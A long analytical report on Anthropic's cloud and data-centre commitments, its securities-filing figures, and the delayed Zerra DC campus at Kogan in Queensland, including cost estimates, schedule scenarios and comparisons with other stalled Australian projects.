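Much of Anthropic's computing comes from cloud companies, which own the buildings and chips and charge for their use. Anthropic has promised to spend at least US$121.3 billion with Google, US$110.0 billion with Amazon and US$44.9 billion with Microsoft. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the companies deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). All three have invested in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic has warned investors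 that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Anthropic also buys from companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, often called neoclouds. One of them, CoreWeave, signed a multi-year deal in April 2026 (Carroll, *Anthropic raises 65B as its AI infrastructure buildout accelerates*). SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, sells Anthropic capacity in a similar way. Anthropic agreed to pay it US$1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Later deals raised the possible total to US$120.5 billion.

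A third option is to lease only the chips. A financing company borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic for use in someone else's data centre. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one such deal, worth about US$36 billion, which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for Google's TPU chips. Dina puts the loan at US$35 billion and reports that Google backs it, while Augment says the chip designer Broadcom supports the chips' resale value. Both accounts of the backing could be true, because one company can back the rent and another the value of the equipment.

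Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to US$42 billion to pay its chip rent. The 9% annual interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. At that rate, a US$1 billion loan would grow to about US$1.54 billion in five years.

Finally, Anthropic can lease a whole building and decide later which chips to put in it. It calls its version of this "Anthropic Direct". Partners find the land and power, then build and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases the chips separately. Global Data Center Hub quotes the aim as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Securing the building first makes sense because it and its grid connection take years, while better chips come out frequently. Anthropic can run Claude on four families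 of chips, so it has some freedom to choose late.

The Queensland lease looks like an Anthropic Direct deal, though Anthropic has not publicly called it one. Zerra DC provides buildings rather than computing, Anthropic's subsidiary has reportedly leased the first stage, and no report names the chips.

A project in Louisiana shows how such a deal can work. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner turned data centre developer, began a 330 MW campus there in October. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* that the data centre company Fluidstack will lease and operate the campus, and that Anthropic will supply the chips. Only 245 MW would reach the computers, so the first building at Kogan, with 360 MW of servers, would have about one and a half times the computing capacity.

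### The main deals of 2025 and 2026

The table covers the largest deals and some smaller ones for comparison. Newsio's *Google and Anthropic announce cloud deal worth tens of billions of dollars* (2025) and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describe the earlier cloud deals. A dash means the source in the last column gives no figure.

| Date | Partner | Value (US$) | Capacity | Place and expected start | Source |
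|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Google | Tens of billions | Over 1 GW | 2026 | Newsio |
| Nov 2025 | Fluidstack | 50 billion | – | United States, from 2026 | Carroll |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft | At least 44.9 billion | – | – | Sean |
| Apr 2026 | Amazon | Over 100 billion in ten years | Up to 5 GW | – | InterCapital |
| Apr 2026 | Google and Broadcom | – | About 3.5 GW | 2027 to 2031 | InterCapital |
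| May to Oct 2026 | SpaceX | Up to 120.5 billion | – | United States, from May 2026 | Forlini |
| By June 2026 | Over a dozen landlords, with a Google guarantee under discussion | – | Over 1 GW | United States | Sydney Sun |
| By Aug 2026 | Google-backed chip lease | 35 billion | – | Five data centres | Dina |
| Aug 2026 | Theseus Infrastructure | – | – | United States at first | Macquarie |
| Aug 2026 | Riot Platforms | 9 billion | – | – | Parekh |
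| About 1 Sept 2026 | Lambda | 35 billion | – | – | 李 |
| Sept 2026 | Rum Group | 13.7 billion | – | – | 李 |
| Sept 2026 | Zerra DC | – | 0.36 GW | Kogan, from 2027 | Constantin and Voltgrid News |
| Oct 2026 | Hut 8 and Fluidstack | – | 0.33 GW | Louisiana, second quarter of 2027 | Parekh |
| By Nov 2026 | Nscale | 45 billion | – | United States | Constantin |

The evidence for these deals varies. The Theseus row comes from the partners' own release, and SpaceX's prospectus confirms the first version of its contract. The Microsoft minimum and the SpaceX total come from Anthropic's securities filings, as reported by people who read them. Most of the rest comes from press and investor accounts. Some rows may overlap; for example, the Louisiana campus could be one of the preliminary leases from June.

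Some of Anthropic's computing deals may not provide everything promised. Anthropic may cancel the Lambda contract because Lambda missed a deadline to lease a building, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience. He says up to US$44.6 billion of computing from Nscale depends on finance that Nscale has yet to find. Together the two contracts are worth almost US$80 billion, far more than the Queensland campus.

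### Why Theseus is a separate venture

Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC announced Theseus Infrastructure on 10 August 2026, five weeks before the Queensland lease. The venture will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic, "with an initial focus on the United States", according to their release. It is separate from the Queensland project but easy to confuse with it, because both have Anthropic as anchor tenant and involve the Macquarie name.

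Theseus is jointly owned by GIC and funds run by Macquarie Asset Management, the part of the Macquarie group that invests money for outside clients such as pension funds. Macquarie Capital, the reported backer of Zerra DC, is a different part of the group that advises companies and invests Macquarie's own money. The Theseus release mentions neither Zerra DC nor Macquarie Capital, and no known source links the two projects. Theseus could expand abroad later, because its American focus is only "initial", but that would not make Kogan one of its sites.

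GIC and Zerra DC are both Singaporean, but there is no sign that GIC has a stake in Zerra DC. GIC does own part of Anthropic. GIC (2026) announced that it was a lead investor in Anthropic's US$30 billion funding round in February. It therefore stands to gain if Anthropic succeeds, and to lose if it fails, as both shareholder and landlord.

In the Theseus release, Anthropic promised to cover any increase in electricity prices that those American sites caused for consumers. It has made no such promise about Kogan, and Queensland households could reasonably ask for the same terms.

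### What the November filing adds

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, so it had to publish its accounts and commitments. In its filing of 2 November, it reported about US$895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

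Earlier reports gave much lower totals. In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* put expected spending with six partners at US$518 billion or more over a decade, and Forlini's range in October was US$542 billion to US$567 billion. These totals cover different sets of contracts, and Anthropic was also signing new ones. Global Data Center Hub takes three figures from the October filing, which overlap and so cannot simply be added:

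- US$265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June.
- US$321.4 billion of leases that had not started by then.
- About US$245 billion of new or amended agreements after June.

An amendment on 10 November raised Anthropic's total compute commitments from US$895.4 billion to US$900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes a further US$150 billion to US$175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

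Anthropic has commitments of about US$70.7 billion falling due in the twelve months after September. Its third-quarter revenue was just under US$17 billion, or US$68 billion a year at that pace, so it has to keep growing to cover them. Amodei has said that if Anthropic orders too little capacity, its customers may leave for competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it.

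The same filing shows the cost of a computing shortage. Anthropic made an operating loss of US$567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of US$974 million in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on US$5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which costs "significantly more" than long-term capacity, and US$2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, which much of the coverage leaves out, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about US$1.4 billion.

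Short-term computing is still expensive and made up about half of Anthropic's US$9.9 billion computing and infrastructure expense in the quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that total computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic has not published the price difference between short-term and long-term capacity, but if short-term capacity cost 50% more, the extra expense was about US$1.7 billion for the quarter.

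Anthropic plans to replace this short-term capacity as its own leased data centres open. A Queensland building that opened in 2027 could replace a small part of it. Cape Fear Advisors also note that US$213.8 billion of the commitments, almost a quarter, are conditional or can be cancelled. The conditions include a supplier's ability to get "financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals". If the filing counts the Queensland lease at all, the lease probably belongs in this group, because Zerra DC has no planning permission.

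The lease is also a small part of the total in money. The first building accounts for A$8 billion of the campus's value. If Anthropic's rent over the whole lease came to twice that, it would be about US$11 billion, or a little over 1% of Anthropic's commitments, not counting chips.

### The campus's share of Anthropic's capacity

Parekh says Anthropic has committed to rent or lease about 15 GW in the coming years, which is the best available total for its planned capacity. It is unclear whether that figure covers only the servers or all the power the sites need, so the table compares Kogan with it both ways.

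| Share of 15 GW | First building | Four buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Peak demand | 3.6% | 14.4% |

The four-building column is hypothetical because Anthropic has reportedly leased only the first building. Anthropic reportedly plans 1.4 GW in Australia, which would be about 9% of the 15 GW, whichever sites it chose.

The published deals support a similar answer. The capacities listed above total about 11 GW, of which Kogan is 3%. That total leaves out SpaceX, Microsoft, Lambda, Nscale and Theseus, and including them would reduce Kogan's share. It also counts Amazon's "up to" 5 GW in full. Kogan's share would rise if any of the other counted deals failed.

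Measured AI, a newsletter about data centre construction that Parekh cites, projects that Anthropic will have 5 GW of capacity this year, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. If the whole first building opened in 2027, its servers would account for almost 4% of that year's total and 8% of the 4.5 GW added that year. The site is therefore more important to Anthropic's growth in 2027 than to its long-term plans.

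### Why Australia

李 lists cheap land among the reasons for AI companies' interest in Australia, but it is unlikely to have been decisive. At an illustrative A$20,000 a hectare, the whole Kogan property would cost about A$15 million, or 0.05% of the campus's reported value. Land elsewhere at ten times the price would still cost only about 0.5% of that value. A large block with few neighbours beside a major substation is much harder to find.

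Kanchwala and 李 both mention renewable energy. Australia has plenty of sun and wind, but the campus would connect to a grid that still relies heavily on coal, and Zerra DC has not ruled out gas. Anthropic uses gas in the United States, and in November it agreed to spend US$3.4 billion on gas generation equipment for data centres (Hong 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*). Clean power may have made Australia more attractive, but Anthropic seems to care more about getting power soon than about its source.

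Speed is probably the better explanation. 李 describes shortages of land, power and grid connections in the main American and Asian markets. Australia still has room to expand, and OpenAI has already signed a power deal for a data centre in Sydney. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing, so a site scheduled to open in 2027 had obvious appeal.

Political conditions also favoured the site. In September, AAP still described the state government and regional council as wanting to go "full steam ahead". Anthropic already had a memorandum with the federal government. Australia is also a close American ally, which lowers the risk that either country would restrict exports of advanced chips to the site. Data centres had become an issue in the American midterm elections, and Anthropic may have expected less opposition in Queensland, but the submissions and the freeze have removed much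 of that advantage.

Being close to users would make little difference to how quickly Claude answers a single question. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds to travel from eastern Australia to California and back, while Claude often takes several seconds to finish an answer. The delay grows when an AI agent has to exchange many messages with a customer's computer, and a hundred exchanges would add about 15 seconds.

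The building would probably serve people outside Australia too. It would provide almost 4% of Anthropic's projected capacity in 2027, while Australia accounts for less than 2% of the world economy. Anthropic also uses much of its capacity for training rather than serving users. The campus could handle American requests when Queensland demand is low, since 2 am in Brisbane is 8 am in California during the northern winter. Sending those requests to Kogan overnight would keep expensive chips in use, but it would also bring the campus closer to the constant electricity use assumed in the highest estimates.

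Data location is a stronger argument. Banks, hospitals and government agencies often want their data processed in Australia, and some must keep it there. Amazon already offers Claude from Australian data centres, so Anthropic doesn't need Kogan to start serving these customers, but it may need more local capacity as they use AI more. But American law can require an American company to hand over data it holds abroad, so an Australian building would only partly meet Jarrod Bleijie's test of "data sovereignty".

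### Expanding while urging a slower frontier

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei publicly called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, citing the danger of misuse. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who lead two of Anthropic's main competitors, supported him. Anthropic signed the Queensland lease the following Wednesday. 李 criticised the company in an article's headline, asking whether it was calling for an AI slowdown while expanding its computing power.

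The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and a company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to less careful competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but that other measures to "pace the frontier" would have to apply across the industry. He also concludes that Anthropic's business plan centres on using AI to build better AI, and that the company will need still more computing.

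On 30 November, three days after the freeze, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones.

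These steps show that Anthropic will accept some delay without waiting for competitors to do the same, which Mowshowitz had doubted a month earlier. But they are small compared with contracts that run to 2045. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei announced no limit on how much computing Anthropic would buy.

Anthropic's supporters could reply that Kogan is beside the point because it would mainly run finished models for users. A company can serve more customers without making its models more capable, and there is good evidence that Anthropic needs capacity to serve users. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude reported that usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

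This reply works only if new user demand fills the new building, because computing capacity is largely interchangeable. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to different chips at different cloud companies. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 MW in the United States, with 600 MW for training and 400 MW for users. If it opened 360 MW in Queensland and moved that much of its user traffic there, it could raise training in the United States to 960 MW, an increase of 60%, without training anything at Kogan. If user demand grew by 360 MW at the same time, training would stay at 600 MW.

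Rapid growth makes that plausible, but Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training this year as on inference, according to Parekh, so at least some of the capacity freed in the United States would probably go to training.

Running a finished model can also directly speed up the development of frontier models. Anthropic's researchers use Claude to write code and run experiments, and some training methods require a model to produce huge numbers of answers for grading. This work counts as inference, and a data centre in Queensland could do it as easily as it could answer customers' queries. Anthropic warned investors in November that it may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo.

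Anthropic's financial commitments also put pressure on it not to pause. To meet them, it needs more customers and revenue, and customers tend to move to whichever company has the best model. Every long lease therefore makes a long pause harder to afford. The Queensland lease adds only a little to that pressure, so it is weak evidence that Amodei's calls are insincere. The US$900 billion total is stronger evidence. Anthropic could answer the charge of insincerity better by publishing how much of its capacity goes to training, or by promising to limit that amount, than by pointing to the intended use of one building.

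## What the delay means for Zerra DC and for Anthropic

The first building at Kogan is very unlikely to fully open in 2027. Mid-2028 is about the earliest realistic date, and 2029 is quite possible. Zerra DC has more at stake than Anthropic because it probably needs both planning permission and a tenant before it can borrow money to build. Anthropic can rent elsewhere, though it may pay more for computing while it waits.

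The only reported effect so far is the later decision. There are no reports that a lender has pulled out or that Anthropic wants to leave. The joint statement that AAP reported on 1 December appears to be either company's latest public comment on the campus, and the published parts give no new opening date. Most of the costs and dates that follow are therefore estimates.

### The revised schedule

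In September the premier expected the campus to open in 2027, and Sean writes that Anthropic hoped to start using the first stage that year. The freeze lasts until 10 March 2027. If the council then moved quickly, the next steps might be:

1. The council approves the first building on 31 March.
2. Submitters have 20 business days to appeal, until about 29 April. A council approval normally takes effect only after that.
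3. Zerra DC gets its building and engineering permits and starts construction in May.

That would leave eight months of 2027 to put up the building, connect it to the grid and install the servers. Even very fast American projects have taken longer. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, received its first AI chips about a year after construction began in June 2024, and Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic took about as long to go from farmland to first use. At that pace, the first servers at Kogan would start running in about May 2028.

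A project in the Northern Territory suggests a slower pace. *Exclusive-Australian outback data centre pulls timeline after regulator stalls* (Clark and Kaye, 2026) reports that the startup Energy North planned to have "first power" at its campus in June 2028, two years after it filed its plans. Two years from Zerra DC's application would be August 2028, or late November with the freeze added. This is a weak benchmark because Energy North has since dropped its date and also planned to build its own gas and solar supply.

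The Louisiana campus that will house Anthropic's chips looks much faster to build, with six to nine months between the start of work and the planned opening. A developer can probably build that quickly only if it already has its permits, power and main electrical equipment. Zerra DC lacks at least the permits.

Connecting to the grid could take longer than constructing the building. Although the Braemar substation is close, Zerra DC still needs a connection contract with Powerlink and its own substation. Large transformers often take two years or more to arrive. If Zerra DC waits for approval before ordering them, the first building may not have full power until 2029. It is not publicly known whether the company has ordered any.

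Zerra DC also needs water for construction, and proposes to use mainly processed water from nearby gas operations, according to Voltgrid News. But QGC, a gas producer owned by Shell, has asked the council not to approve the campus until Zerra DC guarantees that the campus will not affect gas operations. QGC may not be the intended supplier, but Zerra DC has good reason to settle the dispute before it needs water from the local gas industry. QGC says it is willing to work with the developer, and the freeze gives them time to negotiate.

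Zerra DC could still open a small part of the building in late 2027 if it used prefabricated halls and already had the equipment on order. That would let the premier say the campus had opened on time, but it would give Anthropic little computing capacity.

The freeze is only one reason 2027 is now unlikely. Public submissions closed on 11 November. If the council had approved the campus in mid-December, the appeal period would have run until late January because of the Christmas break. A year of construction would then have taken the project into early 2028, so the original schedule was already very tight. The freeze accounts for only about three months of the delay.

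### What waiting costs Zerra DC

Zerra DC shares the risk with its partners. Australian Data Centres, which is majority-owned by Dexus, has a 25% stake in the consortium behind the campus, according to Morningstar's *Australia's Macquarie Invests in Singaporean Data-Center Developer* (2026). The other members are Zerra DC and Macquarie Capital, which also bought a stake of undisclosed size in Zerra DC in October. Macquarie Capital could therefore lose money on both the campus and its developer.

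The most direct expense is holding costs, which include interest, staff, consultants and any payments needed to keep control of the land. If the partners have spent A$200 million so far and their capital costs 10% a year, the 103-day freeze would cost them about A$5.6 million. The same delay halfway through construction would cost far more, because by then they might have spent A$1.8 billion on the first building.

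The delay could add more to costs through rising construction prices than through holding costs. If the first building accounts for a quarter of the campus's estimated construction cost, it would cost about A$3.6 billion. With prices rising by 5% a year, a 103-day delay would add about A$50 million. The rent is mostly postponed rather than lost, because the lease term usually starts at handover.

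Delay can also change the terms of a loan. Lenders rarely release construction money before a project has planning permission, and their offers usually expire. If an offer expires during the freeze, Zerra DC may have to accept a higher interest rate or put in more of its own money. A lender will also want to know how much time Anthropic has left before it can withdraw.

Zerra DC faces a harder choice over equipment orders. If it orders transformers now, it may pay for equipment it cannot use, but waiting could lose it its place in the manufacturer's schedule and turn a three-month planning delay into a much longer one. It could probably move batteries and generators to another project, but transformers built for Braemar's voltages would be harder to reuse.

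A long delay may also affect Zerra DC's place in the grid queue. A network company generally plans around customers that have signed connection contracts, so a rival that signs first could take spare capacity that Zerra DC was counting on. Powerlink might then have to repeat its studies or require more work on the network. There is no sign that this has happened.

The biggest risk is that Anthropic leaves. Sean's newsletter refers to lease conditions that the parties have yet to meet, which suggests that the agreement is not yet fully binding. If the agreement has a sunset date, the freeze could use up 103 days of the time for meeting those conditions, and Anthropic could ask for a lower rent in return for an extension.

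Zerra DC would have few other customers for a site this large. According to Allens' *Built to scale*, the data centre company CDC recently won the largest data centre contract in Australian history, at 555 MW. The previous record was 250 MW, which is less than the first building's 360 MW. A new customer might also want a different design. Zerra DC could instead divide the building among several smaller tenants, but that would take longer and might make a lender more cautious.

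Dexus may also find it harder to bring in new investors. New Project Media's *AUSTRALIA*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Australian Data Centres was looking for outside investors in its projects. In its industry commentary, Dexus stresses the value of sites that already have power and approvals. Kogan has a prospective tenant and a nearby substation but no planning approval, so an investor would probably pay less for a share now than after March.

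A long delay at Kogan would hurt Zerra DC badly but need not ruin it, because the company has other business. Its co-founder Kristian Steffensen mentions projects in Australia, Japan and India, and Macquarie Capital's investment is meant to support the wider company.

### What Anthropic loses

Anthropic has probably spent little on the campus so far, because the owner normally funds the land, designs and deposits before the tenant pays any rent. Macquarie and GIC pledged most of the equity for each project in Theseus, their separate venture with Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form venture for AI data centres* (2026). If the Queensland deal divides costs similarly, most of the money at risk belongs to Zerra DC and its partners.

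The delay could still be expensive for Anthropic, because it needs the computing capacity. If 360 MW costs US$4 billion a year under a long contract, including chips, and short-term capacity costs 50% more, replacing all of the building's capacity for 103 days would cost about US$560 million extra. That is far more than Zerra DC's estimated holding costs, but less than 1% of the commitments Anthropic has falling due in the year after September.

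This estimate is near the top of the plausible range. It assumes that Anthropic would have used the entire building from the first day, although large data centres usually open hall by hall. If Anthropic could not find replacement capacity, the delay would instead lead to slower service, stricter usage limits and perhaps lost customers.

If Anthropic has already reserved chips for the building, it would need another data centre to put them in, because chips lose value quickly in storage. Chips are a smaller problem if Anthropic has not yet chosen them.

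### How far other sites could replace Kogan

Anthropic has many alternatives to Western Downs. Voltgrid News mentions its lease with the developer TeraWulf in Kentucky, which Google has agreed to support financially, and its talks over a campus in Edmonton, Canada, with a 920 MW gas plant. The Edmonton plant alone could supply two and a half times the power needed by the servers in the first Western Downs building, but the talks may not lead to a deal.

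Anthropic can't replace Kogan with capacity it already plans to use. If it needs all its planned capacity in Kentucky and Louisiana as well as the 360 MW at Kogan in Queensland, losing Kogan would leave it 360 MW short, and it would have to lease more space or open a planned site earlier. With about 15 GW planned worldwide, it could probably find another 360 MW by 2029. Finding it in 2027 would be much harder and would probably mean paying short-term prices.

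American sites would not help Anthropic serve customers who need their data processed in Australia. For those customers, it could buy more capacity from Amazon's Australian data centres or lease space from another local developer. CDC's 555 MW contract shows that Australian companies can sell capacity on this scale, but not how much they have left or when it will be ready.

### Anthropic's standing with Australian governments

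There is no report that the freeze has damaged Anthropic's relations with any Australian government, but leaving during the freeze would embarrass David Crisafulli and might make other states doubt the company's promises. Leaving after a refusal would do much less harm, because Anthropic could say it had waited for the result.

Anthropic also has to deal with the dispute between the federal and Queensland governments over renewable power. It could offer to pay for new wind farms and batteries even if Queensland did not require them. That would please the federal government, which also controls copyright law and foreign investment approval, without breaking any state rule.

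Anthropic could make another useful gesture by extending its Theseus promise on household power bills to Queensland. The promise would be harder to keep there, because it is difficult to work out how much one data centre raises prices in the wholesale market.

### Four possible outcomes

The table assumes that construction takes 12 to 24 months to reach the first servers and that no one appeals. The decision dates are illustrative.

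| Outcome | Assumed decision | First servers | Anthropic's capacity at Kogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval soon after the freeze | 31 March 2027 | May 2028 to May 2029 | 360 MW |
| Approval with costly conditions | 31 March 2027, followed by six months of redesign | November 2028 to November 2029 | 360 MW, or less if the conditions limit it |
| Long reassessment | 31 March 2028 | May 2029 to May 2030 | 360 MW if Anthropic stays |
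| Refusal | Any date | None | None |

If the project were approved soon after the freeze, Zerra DC would face tens of millions of dollars in extra costs, mostly from higher construction prices, and could then finish arranging its loan. An appeal by an objector could add a year or more to the delay. Objectors generally could not appeal against the merits of a minister's decision, so a lender might prefer a ministerial approval in May to a council approval in March. Anthropic would keep its Australian site but would need other capacity for at least five months beyond the end of 2027.

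The project could be approved with costly conditions. If they raised the first building's construction cost by 10%, or about A$360 million, that would add about A$42 million a year over a 15-year lease at 8% interest. The lease determines whether Zerra DC or Anthropic pays. Anthropic could probably afford it, since the chips would cost far more.

Limits on electricity use could reduce Anthropic's computing capacity and raise its costs. If the data centre had to cut its load by a quarter for four hours every evening, it would lose about 4% of its computing over the day, equivalent to 15 MW of servers. Anthropic could reduce the effect by moving less urgent work to other times. A rule that new wind farms must open before the data centre would be much more serious, because it could delay the first servers by years.

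On the same assumptions as before, each year of a long reassessment would cost Zerra DC and its partners about A$20 million to hold the project and add about A$180 million to the price of the first building. It would also give Anthropic more time to find another site. Anthropic might keep the lease if it owed no rent, since the building could still be useful in 2029 or 2030, but it would stop counting on Kogan for its growth in 2027 and 2028.

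If the project were refused, Zerra DC would lose most of what it had spent on designs and studies unless it overturned the decision in court, though the partners could recover some money from land or equipment. Anthropic would lose 360 MW, or 2.4% of its planned worldwide capacity, and would probably owe no rent. If the lease counted towards Anthropic's reported plan for 1.4 GW in Australia, the company would have to find the full amount elsewhere.

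A refusal might suit Anthropic better than a long reassessment with no clear end, because Anthropic could then commit to another site immediately. Zerra DC would almost certainly prefer the reassessment, which would still leave it a chance to build.

### Other Australian projects that stalled in 2026

Kogan is one of several large Australian proposals that ran into trouble this year. Clark and Kaye's comparisons give approximate sizes for the others.

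| Project | Approximate capacity | What happened | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman, Sydney | 100 MW | Goodman dropped it | Opposition from nearby residents |
| NextDC, Melbourne | 250 MW | NextDC delayed an expansion | Concerns about energy supply |
| Energy North, Northern Territory | 1,000 MW | Energy North dropped its 2028 start date | Environmental review |
| Zerra DC, Kogan | 1,440 MW | Queensland froze the decision | State review of power, water and other effects |

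Goodman's A$1.2 billion Sydney project shows how quickly a developer can change its mind. Constantin reports that Goodman scrapped it in September. On 22 September, according to Information Age, a Goodman manager told senators that the company expected to change the design of its Lane Cove proposal, which is probably the same project, and would decide what to do by the end of the year. Zerra DC's and Anthropic's statements of confidence are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if political opposition grew.

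The comparison is less useful for judging the campus's chances. The Lane Cove site was so close to homes that Goodman could not easily solve the problem without moving, but Zerra DC can address many of the objections at Kogan without changing sites. Goodman's project was also less than a tenth of the size, and Goodman is a much larger property company with many other places to build.

The Northern Territory case is more similar. Energy North's campus, called Project Ares, is also a very large proposal on remote cattle land, and a regulator also delayed it. On 7 October the territory's environment regulator suspended its seven-week deadline for deciding which requirements the project had to meet. It wanted advice from the federal government, which was still working on its data centre policy. In both places, a developer applied before governments had finished writing the rules.

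But Energy North is at an earlier stage. It still has to prepare an environmental impact statement, while Zerra DC has already cleared its federal environmental check. The territory's regulator also had "a low level of confidence" in the proposals for managing the project's effects, including possible disruption to Aboriginal sacred sites. Energy North has no new date for a decision, whereas Queensland's freeze has a fixed end.

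NextDC's delay is a warning about electricity, because energy supply was an obstacle even though its Melbourne expansion was only about a quarter of the size of Project Ares. Planning approval at Kogan would not remove that risk. NextDC is better placed than Zerra DC to survive a delay because it already runs data centres that earn money. In November, Goodman and the American company Digital Realty bought 9.9% of the "troubled" company for about US$476 million, according to Morningstar's *Digital Realty, Goodman Acquire $476 Million Stake in Australia's NextDC* (2026). Investors may be less willing to rescue a campus that does not exist yet.

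Some developers are still expanding their plans. w.media's *Skylab upsizes South Australia data centre to 1.2GW* (2026) reports that Skylab increased its proposal at Cooke Plains by 50% and added a gas plant of up to 840 MW. This suggests that demand for big Australian sites has continued despite this year's setbacks, although a larger proposal is not necessarily approved or funded. That demand could help Zerra DC replace Anthropic if it had to, and Skylab is another possible landlord for Anthropic.
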